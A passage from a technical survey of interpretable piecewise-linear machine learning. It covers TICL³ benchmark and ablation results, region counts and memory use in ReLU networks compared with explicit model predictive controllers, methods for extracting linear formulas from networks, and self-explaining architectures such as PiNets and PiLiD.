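| TabPFNv2 | Foundation model | 86.5 | 88.0 | 82.5 | 83.5 |
| TICL³ | Query-specific linear | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| MAPLE | Query-specific linear | 83.0 | 86.2 | 79.0 | 82.0 |
| EBM | Additive | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
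| NAM | Additive | 82.7 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 80.8 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 84.2 | 86.2 | 79.5 | 81.7 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 84.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 81.6 |
| Random forest | Averaged trees | 84.2 | 86.7 | 79.7 | 82.4 |
| RealMLP | Deep network | 84.6 | 86.2 | 79.0 | 81.6 |
| ModernNCA | Deep network | 84.3 | 86.2 | 79.8 | 81.9 |
| TabR | Deep network | 84.0 | 85.5 | 79.7 | 79.8 |
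| FT-Transformer | Deep network | 83.6 | 86.0 | 78.3 | 81.3 |
| Logistic regression | Linear | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

Averaged over all 386 evaluations, TICL³ trails TabICLv2 by 1.1 percentage points, and it beats CatBoost in 266 of them. In all four collections, it also has a higher average than every deep network trained separately on each table. These are much stronger baselines than the networks with only a few units that Bemporad compared with PARC.

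Two features of the test favour TICL³. Eisenberg and colleagues didn't tune the competing methods to each dataset. CatBoost, for instance, always used 300 trees of depth 6. The limit of 1,600 rows also helps a method that starts from a pretrained network, since models trained from scratch have more to gain from extra data. The results therefore support TICL³ on small tables against competitors with default settings, but don't show how it compares on large ones.

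On 119 regression datasets, the order was similar. The errors here are root mean squared errors divided by the standard deviation of the test targets:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| TabICLv2, average of several runs | 0.479 |
| TabICLv2, one run | 0.482 |
| TabPFNv2 | 0.506 |
| TICL³ | 0.515 |
| CatBoost | 0.537 |
| Random forest | 0.550 |
| LightGBM | 0.566 |
| MAPLE | 0.571 |
| XGBoost | 0.587 |
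| EBM | 0.601 |
| Ridge regression | 0.702 |

TICL³ closes 85% of the gap between ridge regression and a single run of the network that guides it. The comparison did not include deep networks trained on each table, and Eisenberg and colleagues did not test the explanations for regression.

### What each part contributes

On ten of the classification datasets, Eisenberg and colleagues removed parts of TICL³ to see what each one does. "Nonzero explanations" counts the queries for which at least one input contributes to the score:

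| Version | Accuracy | Nonzero explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model only | 76.1% | 100% |
| Local model only, 400 neighbours | 90.2% | 68% |
| Both, 400 neighbours (standard) | 89.9% | 100% |
| Both, 30 neighbours | 91.2% | 100% |

The local correction raises the shared model's accuracy by almost 14 points. The shared model does not make the local model more accurate, and its main benefit is giving every query a nonzero explanation.

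Whether that is a benefit depends on why the local coefficients were zero. If the network gives nearly the same probability to all 400 neighbours, no input makes much difference there, and zeros are correct. The penalty in the combined model pulls its formula towards the shared coefficients instead of towards zero, so the formula can show effects from the whole dataset that are weak or absent near the query.

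Standard scores for explanations are inconclusive. One measures how steadily the predicted probability falls as inputs are replaced with their averages, starting with the input that most supports the prediction. A model can do well on this test because it is simple. The shared model alone scored 0.61 and the full method 0.53, although the shared model was far less accurate.

### Speed

TICL³ runs the network for every query and then does extra work, so it can't be faster than the same network alone. These are average times on the CC-18 datasets, where prediction covers all the test rows of a dataset:

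| Method | Accuracy | Preparation (seconds) | Prediction (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, eight runs averaged | 87.4% | 0.95 | 5.46 |
| TabICLv2, one run | 87.1% | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| TICL³, standard | 85.6% | 5.52 | 6.85 |
| TICL³, fast | 86.1% | 5.84 | 1.50 |
| TICL³, regional | 85.6% | 6.74 | 0.85 |

TICL³ uses one run of TabICLv2, so the fair comparison is with the second row. The standard version takes nine times as long as the network to predict and is 1.5 points less accurate. The fast version, which uses 30 neighbours and fewer steps in each fit, takes twice as long. It is more accurate than the standard version, but in the test on ten datasets, using 30 neighbours made the predicted probability fall less steadily as inputs were replaced.

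TICL³'s speed advantage appears when someone also wants explanations. It produces a prediction and its explanation in about 27 milliseconds. LIME took almost 15 seconds to explain one of the same predictions, and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, took 54 seconds. Other explainers matched TICL³'s speed per query, but only after at least 41 seconds of training on each dataset.

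### What the coefficients leave out

The contributions and the baseline add up exactly to the class score, because they are the terms of the formula that computes it. They don't always add up to the probability, because TICL³ sets scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If three classes score 0.7, 0.5 and −0.2, their probabilities are 0.58, 0.42 and 0, and no single input accounts for the change.

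The coefficients also apply to processed inputs. TICL³ standardizes each column, makes its distribution more like a bell curve and pulls in extreme values, so a coefficient for age isn't an effect per year. It also replaces categories with whole numbers and treats these as quantities, so if three cities are coded 1, 2 and 3, a single coefficient covers all three.

The larger omission is how the formula was chosen. The network selects the 400 similar rows and supplies the targets for the fit, and the coefficients explain neither step. A reader can inspect the retrieved rows but can't see why the network's representations put them close to the query. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which means that a feature with a coefficient of zero can still affect the prediction. Suppose a loan model gives an applicant's postcode a coefficient of zero. With a different postcode, the network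 might retrieve other rows, and the new formula might lead to a refusal. An auditor who relied on the coefficient would wrongly conclude that the postcode played no part.

Small changes can also switch the formula abruptly. LOESS gives zero weight to the furthest example in the neighbourhood, so examples enter and leave smoothly. In TICL³, the 400th row still has some weight, which drops straight to zero when another row takes its place.

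Eisenberg and colleagues checked the coefficients on four artificial tasks where they knew which inputs had generated each label. In one, the label depends on the product x₁x₂ if x₁₁ is negative, and on the squares of x₃ to x₆ otherwise. They told each method how many inputs to pick and used an F1 score, where 1 is perfect, to measure the overlap with the correct ones. TICL³ averaged 0.54, MAPLE 0.49 and EBM 0.46, although MAPLE did better than TICL³ on one task.

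Four methods that explain TabICLv2 after the fact, including LIME and KernelSHAP, scored higher than TICL³ on every task. LIME averaged 0.71. Eisenberg and colleagues include these scores only for reference, because the methods don't determine any prediction. Still, someone who wants to know which inputs matter in the data would have learned more on these tasks from an approximate explanation of the network than from TICL³'s exact coefficients. One likely reason is the problem with zeros that Plumb and colleagues described. If all the neighbours have a negative x₁₁, its coefficient can be close to zero even though x₁₁ determined which rule applied.

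### Stored regions and empty explanations

Atkeson and colleagues suggested saving space and time by fitting local models at fixed locations in advance. The regional version of TICL³ does this. It groups the training rows by representation, chooses up to 64 rows as anchors, and fits a linear model around each one. For a query, it blends the formulas of the eight most similar anchors, which makes it a mixture of linear experts with a neural gate.

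The regional version is almost as accurate as the standard version, but its explanations are often empty. All the coefficients for the predicted class are zero for 73.3% of queries on the artificial tasks and 43.8% on real data. For these queries, the prediction is a blend of constants that varies only with the network's choice of anchors. The coefficients are zero partly because the penalty on their absolute size is ten times as strong as in the standard version, and partly because there is no shared model. On the artificial tasks, the regional version's accuracy was 71.0% and the standard version's 70.6%, while their F1 scores were 0.10 and 0.54. The readable coefficients therefore contributed little to the regional version's accuracy on these tasks, and most of it came from the neural gate.

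Both versions still need the network to compute an internal representation of every query, so they can't use a foundation model that returns only predictions. They also have to keep the training set, because the network uses it as context. For a table with 20 inputs, the 21 coefficients that explain a prediction are few enough to read, but the model that produces them is larger than the network alone.

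## Memory: how many regions each stored number buys

Sharkey objected that explicit models have to store every piece separately, while a network stores only its weights. How much memory the network saves depends a great deal on whether we count the regions it could have or the ones it has after training.

### Two storage formulas

Take an explicit model with K regions, n inputs and m outputs. If its gate gives each region an affine score, as PARC's general gate does, the gate takes K(n + 1) numbers. The affine functions take another Km(n + 1), so the total is

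K(n + 1)(m + 1).

With two inputs and one output, this is six numbers per region, or five if the gate uses prototypes. Some divisions into convex regions don't fit either gate. For those, the model has to store the sides of its regions, at n + 1 numbers per side.

A ReLU network with L hidden layers of M units stores

(n + 1)M + (L − 1)(M + 1)M + (M + 1)m

numbers. The three terms cover the first hidden layer, the other hidden layers and the output. Each extra layer adds M(M + 1) numbers, so storage grows linearly with depth. A network with two inputs, one output and four hidden layers of ten units stores 30 + 330 + 11 = 371 numbers.

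The number of regions can grow much faster. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that when M is at least n, some choice of weights gives at least

⌊M/n⌋^(n(L − 1)) × [C(M, 0) + C(M, 1) + … + C(M, n)]

regions. Here ⌊M/n⌋ is M/n rounded down, and C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of M. For the network with 371 numbers, this is 25³ × (1 + 10 + 45) = 875,000. An explicit model with as many regions would store 5.25 million numbers, about 14,000 times as many. A fifth layer would add 110 numbers to the network and multiply the bound by 25.

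The M in the square brackets is the width of the last hidden layer. *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2018) uses the number of layers there instead, which would give only 171,875 in this example.

A network without depth has far fewer regions for the same memory. With a single hidden layer of 92 units, it stores 369 numbers and has at most 4,279 regions.

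### How folding multiplies regions

Deep networks reach these numbers by folding the input space. Take one input x between 0 and 1 and a layer of two units, and combine the units as

t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½).

As x goes from 0 to ½, t(x) rises from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as x continues to 1. The layer folds the interval at its midpoint, so 0.1 and 0.9 both give 0.2. Applying t again folds the result, so 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 all give 0.4. The graph has two straight pieces after one fold, four after two and 1,024 after ten, and ten folds take only 20 units. The sum that combines the units is affine, so the next layer can absorb it into its own weights.

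Montúfar and colleagues fold each input separately and more than once per layer. In the network with four layers of ten units, each of the first three layers uses five units for each input. Five units fold an input's range into five stacked segments, so the layer folds a 5 × 5 grid of squares into a single square. After three layers, 25³ = 15,625 small squares of the original space lie in one stack. The last layer's ten units add ten lines across the stack, which can cut it into 56 areas, and unfolding the stack copies these areas into all 15,625 squares.

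### Pieces that change together

A network that folds its input can't choose its pieces independently. When the interval is folded twice, the later layers receive the same value, 0.4, for the inputs 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, so any change to those layers that raises the output at 0.1 raises it by the same amount at the other three. The 875,000 formulas in the larger example have 2.6 million coefficients, but 371 numbers determine them all.

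Montúfar and colleagues call this a rigidity and suggest that it may help deep networks generalize to new examples. The rigidity helps when the target repeats in a way that folding can match, but otherwise a network may save no memory.

For example, Karg and Lucia prove that ReLU networks can represent a large class of explicit controllers exactly. They write each output as the difference of two convex PWA functions, then represent a convex function with r pieces by a network with r layers of n + 1 units each. By the storage formula, this network takes about n + 2 times as many numbers as the r affine functions. In their small example, a controller with two inputs and five regions splits into two convex functions with three pieces each. The two networks take 74 numbers, while the five regions take 30, at six numbers each.

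A smaller exact network may exist, but *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that the known conditions for exact representation depend on the number of regions, which typically grows exponentially with the size of the control problem. In practice, engineers train a network to approximate the controller, and any memory saving has to come from the approximation.

### Regions in trained networks

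Small changes to a folding network's weights leave its regions in place, so the construction is not a freak case that vanishes under the slightest disturbance. But ordinary weights are usually nowhere near it. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied networks with random weights, which is how training starts. They proved an upper bound on the average number of regions per unit of volume that depends on the total number of units but not on the number of layers. For the whole input space, they estimate about

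Nⁿ/n!

regions, where N is the total number of units, and their experiments agree.

For 40 units and two inputs, the estimate is 800 regions instead of 875,000. An explicit model with 800 regions stores 4,800 numbers, so the network's memory advantage shrinks from a factor of 14,000 to 13. Depth also no longer saves memory, because a single layer of 40 units has about the same number of regions and stores only 161 numbers.

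The reason is easiest to see with one input, where a unit adds a breakpoint wherever its weighted sum crosses zero. To add many breakpoints, the unit needs a sum that crosses zero many times, which requires either very large weights or precisely coordinated weights in earlier layers. Folding relies on this coordination, which random weights rarely have and gradient descent seems to have trouble finding.

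Hanin and Rolnick checked this by counting regions during training. On handwritten digits, the number fell slightly at first and then recovered. They also trained networks on tasks that reward extra regions, such as memorizing random labels for random points in a plane. A network with three layers of 32 units started near the predicted 4,608 regions and never exceeded a small multiple of that. The bound by Montúfar and colleagues shows that the same network could have almost 35 million regions.

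*Expressivity Saturation* reports exact counts for a network of this shape on a similar task, within a square. These are averages over five runs:

| Points to memorize | Regions before training | After 10,000 passes through the data | After 50,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
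| 5,000 | 1,151 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 68 | 41 |

Up to 500 points, a harder task produces more regions, but beyond that the number falls and eventually collapses. With 10,000 points, the network failed to form a useful boundary between the classes, and none of the drops beyond 500 points reflect an efficient solution. The optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) also matters. In the test with 5,000 points, switching to plain stochastic gradient descent left 962 regions instead of 452.

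Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring how many regions each stored number provides in practice. Networks with three equal layers were trained to copy PWA functions of one input, and a run counted as successful if the error stayed within 0.02. For a function with four pieces, the smallest network that succeeded in all three runs had 108 units, although the theoretical minimum is two. By the storage formula, 108 units take 2,773 numbers, while a list of the four pieces takes 11 (three breakpoints and eight coefficients). For 16 pieces, the network needed 144 units and 4,849 numbers, while a list needs 47. No network succeeded on functions with 24 or 32 pieces, even with 192 units. Better training might well narrow this gap, but for a function of one input with a few known pieces, a list clearly takes fewer numbers.

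More inputs favour networks. A layer of 40 units with typical weights has 821 regions with two inputs and 1.2 billion with ten, while its storage grows only from 161 numbers to 481. The increase doesn't require folding, because 40 flat boundaries can cross in many more ways in ten dimensions than in two. *Expressivity Saturation* shows the same effect on a small scale. Before training, a network with three layers of 32 units had about 1,150 regions in a square and 12,657 in a cube.

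However, most of those 1.2 billion regions would never contain a data point, so an explicit model would not need to reproduce them. A fair test would compare the memory each kind of model needs to perform the same task.

### Memory for explicit controllers

Control engineering provides such a test. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller uses a model of a machine to plan its next several commands, applies the first one, then plans again. Each plan solves an optimization problem with limits on quantities such as force and position. If the model and the limits are linear and the objective is quadratic, the best command is a PWA function of the machine's state. Each region corresponds to a set of limits that the best plan reaches, and within it one affine formula gives the command.

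Explicit MPC computes all the regions in advance, so the controller only has to look up a formula. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of limits and with the horizon, the number of steps the controller plans ahead. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) still gives this growth as the reason explicit MPC quickly becomes impractical for larger problems.

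Karg and Lucia trained networks to imitate two explicit controllers in simulation. The first steers two masses that hang between two walls on springs, by pushing one of them. It plans seven steps ahead and has 2,317 regions. The second balances a pendulum on a cart, plans ten steps ahead and has 1,638 regions. Both systems have four inputs and one output. The main measure was the settling time, meaning how long the controller takes to bring the system to its target, averaged over 10,000 simulations:

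| Controller | Masses: memory (kB) | Masses: extra settling time | Pendulum: memory (kB) | Pendulum: extra settling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact explicit MPC | 691.9 | 0% | 444.7 | 0% |
| Refitted explicit, more regions | 431.8 | 2.0% | 191.5 | 89.7% |
| Refitted explicit, fewer regions | 38.3 | 11.3% | 137.1 | 127.3% |
| Polynomial | 2.00 | 40.7% | 2.00 | 127.6% |
| Deep network | 1.93 | 1.5% | 4.77 | 3.8% |
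| Shallow network | 2.02 | 12.5% | 5.63 | 6.0% |

The refitted controllers take their regions from an explicit controller with a shorter horizon and fit new affine functions in them. The deep networks have six hidden layers, with six units each for the masses and ten each for the pendulum. They use 0.28% and 1.07% of the exact controllers' memory. (Karg and Lucia's text gives the first figure as 0.23%, but the sizes in their table give 0.28%.)

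The choice of gate explains only part of this large saving. At eight bytes per number, the exact controllers store about 38 and 35 numbers per region, mostly to describe the regions' sides. If affine scores could describe the same regions, the controller for the masses would need only ten numbers per region, or 23,170 in total, which is still 94 times the deep network's 247.

Approximation accounts for some of the rest, because the network doesn't have to reproduce the best command exactly. It kept the masses within their limits from 97.7% as many starting points as the exact controller did, and the pendulum from 95.1% as many. Engineers can correct an unsafe command by projecting it onto the allowed range, which takes some extra computation. The explicit approximations were also at a disadvantage because they inherited their regions. Karg and Lucia did not test a method like PARC, which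 might have needed fewer regions.

Karg and Lucia chose deep networks because depth allows exponentially more regions, but their results don't show that this was why the deep networks did better. The shallow network for the masses can have up to 136,698 regions, 59 times as many as the exact controller, yet its extra settling time was eight times the deep network's, so a shortage of regions can't explain the difference. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may help mainly by making networks easier to train, which would fit these results better. On the pendulum, the shallow network did only slightly worse than the deep one.

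The memory gap widens in larger systems. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Linear Systems* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports an explicit controller with two inputs and 161 regions that stores 2,850 numbers, and a network with 15 units that stores 60. For a chain of four masses with eight inputs, the computation of the explicit controller ran out of memory after finding more than two million regions, while the network stores 500 numbers.

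Unlike Karg and Lucia's networks, these approximate the future cost of being in a given state, and the controller still solves a small optimization problem at every step to find its command. On the chain of masses, this took about an eighth of the computing time of ordinary MPC and led to a total cost 8% higher. He and colleagues also trained a network to output the command directly, as Karg and Lucia did. Its total cost was 40% higher than ordinary MPC's because it fluctuated near the target. A small network that imitates a controller is therefore not always a good substitute for it.

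Networks can also grow large when they must meet a strict error limit. *Data-driven learning of feedback maps for explicit robust predictive control* (2025) describes a network for another controller with four inputs and one output. It met the required margin with a depth of six and 256 units per layer, after training on 735,105 examples. It stores roughly 300,000 numbers, over a thousand times as many as Karg and Lucia's network for the masses. The two controllers are different, so the ratio is only a rough indication of how much a guaranteed margin adds to network size.

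Some newer work compares networks with MPC that solves its optimization problem at each step and so needs no list of regions. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a network controller for type-1 diabetes that needs extra storage for its weights, which take 41 kB, but only about 1 kB of working memory. Solving the optimization problem instead needs at least 110 kB of working memory and took 180 times as long.

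### Time to find the region

The simplest way to find the right region in an explicit model is to test the regions one by one. For the controller with 161 regions, which have about four sides each, this takes up to about 2,500 arithmetic operations. If a perfectly balanced search tree could separate the 2,317 regions for the masses, it would reach the right one in 12 comparisons. Each comparison needs a weighted sum of four inputs, as does the final output, so the whole prediction would take 52 multiplications, compared with 210 for Karg and Lucia's deep network.

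Real trees are larger than this, because a cut through the middle of a region leaves part of it on each side. They can also be very hard to build: the software that Karg and Lucia used could not compute a tree for horizons of three steps or more, and their controllers needed horizons of seven and ten. For shorter horizons, a tree reduced memory by about a quarter. The networks needed no search, and on a cheap microcontroller with 32 kB of working memory they computed a command in 1.6 and 3.8 milliseconds. However, *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* warns that the delay in evaluating an oversized network may outweigh its benefits.

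The comparison is different on graphics processors (GPUs), which apply the same operation to many numbers at once. A dense network multiplies every input by the same matrices, so a GPU can handle thousands of inputs together. In a tree, different inputs follow different paths, and each test depends on the result of the one before it. A gate with affine scores suits a GPU better than a tree does, because a single matrix product computes all K scores and the model then picks the highest. This takes as much work as evaluating a layer of K units, so it is fast for a thousand regions but not for a billion.

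Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue that hardware has influenced which models people use. They think decision trees would be much more common without massively parallel chips. GPU clusters move large amounts of data quickly, which suits dense networks, where every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. If communication were slow but each node could compute a more complicated function, designers would have to favour "localised" models, such as trees and additive models, which combine many inputs only when this substantially improves the predictions. Seet and colleagues expect such models to be easier to interpret and to remain competitive on smaller datasets.

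Seet and colleagues compare six kinds of hardware for this purpose, but they argue by analogy and report no experiments. Analogue electronics already exist, but they think each node can do too little to change which models work best. The candidate they consider most promising computes with tiny mechanical parts made of rigid molecules, and nobody can manufacture it yet. They also doubt that companies would give up performance for interpretability alone, so they want any new hardware to save energy as well.

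## Neural networks that expose their linear pieces

Seet and colleagues expect that companies won't give up performance for readability. If so, companies could keep their neural networks and read the formulas inside them. A ReLU network applies an affine function to each input, and software can compute that function from the weights. Alternatively, a designer can build a network whose last step is a weighted sum that people can read.

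### Extracting a formula by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two units in its first hidden layer and one in its second:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₃ = max(0, h₁ + 2h₂ − 1)

f(x) = 2h₃ + 1.

At the input (1, 2), the sums inside the units are 2, −1 and 1, so h₂ is off and the other two are on. The formula comes from replacing each unit that is off with 0 and each unit that is on with its sum. Then h₃ is x₁ + x₂ − 2, and the output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3, which equals 3 at this input.

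In a larger network, the same substitution is a product of matrices. Let W₁, W₂ and W₃ hold the weights of the two hidden layers and the output, and let b₁, b₂ and b₃ hold their constants. D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The output is then Ax + b, where

A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

b = b₃ + W₃D₂b₂ + W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁.

In the example, A is (2, 2) and b is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3.

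The formula holds for as long as no unit switches, which requires x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 2. The last inequality makes the first one redundant. Repeating this for the other on/off patterns turns the network into an explicit PWA model:

| Region | Output |
|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 2 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ − x₂ > ½ | 4x₁ − 4x₂ − 1 |
| x₁ > x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 1 and 3x₁ − x₂ > 2 | 6x₁ − 2x₂ − 3 |
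| Everywhere else | 1 |

Seven of the eight possible patterns occur. In four of them h₃ is off and the output is 1, so four formulas are enough.

Extracting one formula takes little computation, even in a deep network. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* that the computation grows only linearly with the number of layers. But each formula covers only one region, and a reader who wants to understand the model needs the formulas for all of them.

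### Listing the regions that contain data

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) presents OpenBox, a method that lists only the regions that contain training examples. It runs each example through the network and records which units are on. For each new pattern, it stores the region's formula and the inequalities that bound the region.

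Chu and colleagues tried it on very small networks. One had two inputs and 22 hidden units, and its 20,000 training points produced 266 of the 4.2 million possible activation patterns. Two others, with ten hidden units each, classified 784-pixel pictures of clothing. The network that distinguished coats from pullovers used 23 patterns and was right on 86.8% of test pictures, compared with 83.9% for logistic regression, which uses a single affine function. The other distinguished ankle boots from bags. Trained with constraints that favour non-negative weights and set many weights to zero, it used three patterns and was right 99.9% of the time.

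Three formulas are few enough for a person to inspect, although this task was so easy that logistic regression scored 99.7%. Each formula still has 784 coefficients, one per pixel, and so does each inequality that bounds a region. Chu and colleagues display the coefficients as pictures. For the constrained network on the harder task, these pictures highlight the collar of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover.

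Barua and colleagues counted regions in the same way for networks with one, two and three hidden layers, which had 8, 12 and 28 units in total. The last column gives the number of regions that test examples used but training examples did not:

| Dataset (inputs) | 8 units | 12 units | 28 units | New in testing, 28 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers (4) | 12 | 17 | 35 | 2 of 11 |
| Wheat seeds (7) | 26 | 33 | 52 | 8 of 25 |
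| Phone sensors (6) | 66 | 116 | 1,226 | 86 of 722 |
| Diabetes survey (16) | 14 | 30 | 1,456 | 77 of 1,035 |
| Spam emails (57) | 195 | 357 | 1,981 | 235 of 507 |

The spam dataset has about 3,700 training emails, so in the largest network the average region holds fewer than two of them. Nearly half the regions that test emails fell into contained no training emails. Software can extract the formula for a new region when an email falls into it, but nobody could have reviewed that formula in advance.

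Region counts are worse for images. On handwritten digits, networks that took the 784 pixels directly had between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, almost one per image. Processing the images with a convolutional network first reduced the count to between 3,227 and 6,623, but the formulas then applied to 128 learned features instead of pixels.

Each formula also holds only within its region, which limits its use for questions such as "what if this applicant earned more?" Barua and colleagues estimate the distance to the region's edge by dividing each unit's sum by the length of the unit's own weight vector. This is correct for the first layer, but units in later layers take other units' outputs as inputs, so the result isn't a distance between inputs to the network. In the example network at (1, ½), all three units are on and the sum inside h₃ is ½. Its own weights, 1 and 2, give a distance of 0.22.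 Written in terms of the network's inputs, the sum is 3x₁ − x₂ − 2, and the boundary is only 0.16 away. A change smaller than the estimated distance can therefore switch the formula, so their safe ranges for networks with several layers are unreliable.

For a classifier, the extracted formula gives the exact class scores, which the network then converts into probabilities with a softmax. Barua and colleagues convert each input's contribution from scores to probabilities using the slope of the softmax at that point, which is only approximate unless the change is tiny.

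### Listing every region

The tool in *AffineLens* finds all the regions inside a chosen box, including those without data. It starts with the region around one point and uses linear programmes to find which of its sides lead to a neighbouring region. It crosses those sides, repeats the process until no new regions appear, and then divides each region further using the next layer's units. The search can't miss a region, because a straight path between any two regions crosses a series of shared sides, and the search crosses all such sides.

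These are its counts for trained networks with a single hidden layer:

| Units | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43 | 318 | 852 | 2,684 |
| 32 | 218 | 1,864 | 10,663 | 62,027 |
| 64 | 742 | 15,800 | 188,312 | 2,149,855 |

A network with 64 units, five inputs and one output stores 449 numbers, but the full list of its regions has more than two million entries. Checking up to 64 sides for each region takes as many as 138 million linear programmes. Adding layers makes this worse, because the number of linear programmes grows in the worst case roughly as M^(nL + 1) for L layers of M units and n inputs. The largest count in the paper, 2,294,901, comes from four inputs and four layers of 32 units.

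Common design choices can also increase the number of regions. In one comparison, skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, tripled the number from 7,026 to 21,263. For image classifiers, the tool maps the regions for only two randomly chosen inputs at a time. The paper gives full lists of regions for at most five inputs, while many ordinary tables have 20 or more.

### Networks that output their own coefficients

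A network can also produce the coefficients directly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed networks that compute a list of coefficients θ(x) for each input and then predict

f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θ_d(x)x_d.

This form alone guarantees nothing, because any function g can be written this way. Wherever x₁ isn't zero, setting the coefficient of x₁ to g(x)/x₁ and all the others to 0 makes the weighted sum equal g(x).

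Suppose houses cost €2,000 per square metre, minus €10,000 for each kilometre from the station. A house of 100 square metres that is 5 kilometres away costs €150,000. A network could compute this price using a coefficient of 1,500 for area and 0 for distance. These coefficients would accurately describe the last step of the computation, but a reader would wrongly conclude from them that distance doesn't matter.

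Training therefore needs a penalty that stops the coefficients from changing freely between nearby inputs. By the product rule, the true slopes of f are

∇f(x) = θ(x) + x₁∇θ₁(x) + … + x_d∇θ_d(x).

All the terms after θ(x) come from changes in the coefficients, much as a changing gate alters the slope of a soft mixture. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola penalize the combined size of these terms, ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖. In the house example, the true slopes are 2,000 and −10,000, so the misleading coefficients are off by 500 and 10,000 and receive a large penalty. Coefficients that match the true slopes receive none. Raising the weight of the penalty brings the coefficients closer to the true slopes but gives the network less freedom to fit the data.

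LLSPIN, from *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data* (Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger, 2022), is designed to keep each formula short. A neural network selects the inputs for each row of a table, and a linear model combines them. Different patients can therefore get formulas with different inputs.

For images, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied the coefficients to learned concepts instead of pixels. In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) object that people label such concepts inconsistently. They add that if the concepts were clear, a fixed weighted sum of them would already be readable, and the network would not need coefficients that vary.

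In their own networks, PiNets, an encoder summarizes the image and a decoder turns the summary into one coefficient per pixel. The last step multiplies each coefficient by its pixel's brightness and adds up the results.

Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to detect whether small grey images of squares, circles and triangles contained a triangle. They trained 30 networks of each type and generally kept only those with at least 98% accuracy on validation images. With a poorly chosen decoder, the networks still predicted accurately, but their coefficients looked random. With a decoder that mirrored the convolutional encoder, the coefficients highlighted the triangles. Accuracy therefore did little to constrain the coefficients, as the algebra suggests, and they depended mostly on the decoder's structure.

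PiNets can use a different stability penalty. Training multiplies the image by the coefficients the network produced for it, feeds the result back into the network, and penalizes any change in the coefficients. Suppose a network finds cats by looking for a litter box and then highlights only the cat. The litter box is missing from the second image, so the coefficients change and the penalty rises. The penalty favours coefficients that depend only on the pixels they highlight, but it doesn't require them to match the true slopes.

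With this penalty, PiNets detected the triangles' pixels about as well as Grad-CAM, a standard method that explains a trained network using its gradients. For this comparison, Lobet and Chiaromonte used the true triangles in the test images to choose the best cutoff for each method. Without a cutoff, PiNets did better than Grad-CAM. Marking the triangles in 25 training images made detection almost perfect.

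Averaging ten PiNets also improved detection. The average is as easy to read as a single PiNet because all ten compute weighted sums of the same pixels, so their average is a weighted sum with averaged coefficients. As with TICL³, a reader still can't see why those coefficients apply.

### A readable model beside a network

In *An interpretable neural network model through piecewise linear approximation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) add the output of a readable model to the output of an ordinary network and train the two together. They call the combined model PiLiD. In its readable part, each input has its own curve made of straight pieces. For an input that runs from 0 to 10 with five pieces, PiLiD encodes the value 5 as (1, 1, ½, 0, 0). Each piece's weight is the amount the output rises across that piece, so a value of 5 contributes the first two weights plus half the third.

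These are the results on four real datasets. Bike rentals use mean squared error, where lower is better. The others use AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Model | Bike rentals (error) | Bank marketing (AUC) | Spam (AUC) | Gaming skill (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.215 | 0.856 | 0.923 | 0.811 |
| Additive model with pairs of inputs | 0.101 | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.856 |
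| Neural network | 0.071 | 0.929 | 0.966 | 0.864 |
| PiLiD | 0.068 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.877 |

PiLiD beats the plain network on all four datasets, but its curves explain only part of each prediction because they leave out every interaction between inputs. The additive model also leaves out these interactions, and its error on bike rentals was three times PiLiD's.

The division between the two parts isn't unique either. The network receives the same inputs as the curves, so it could add 3x₁ while the curve for x₁ subtracts 3x₁, and no prediction would change. Guo and colleagues reduce this problem by starting the curves from a linear regression. When they started from random weights instead, PiLiD was sometimes just as accurate, but its curves no longer matched the functions that generated the artificial data.

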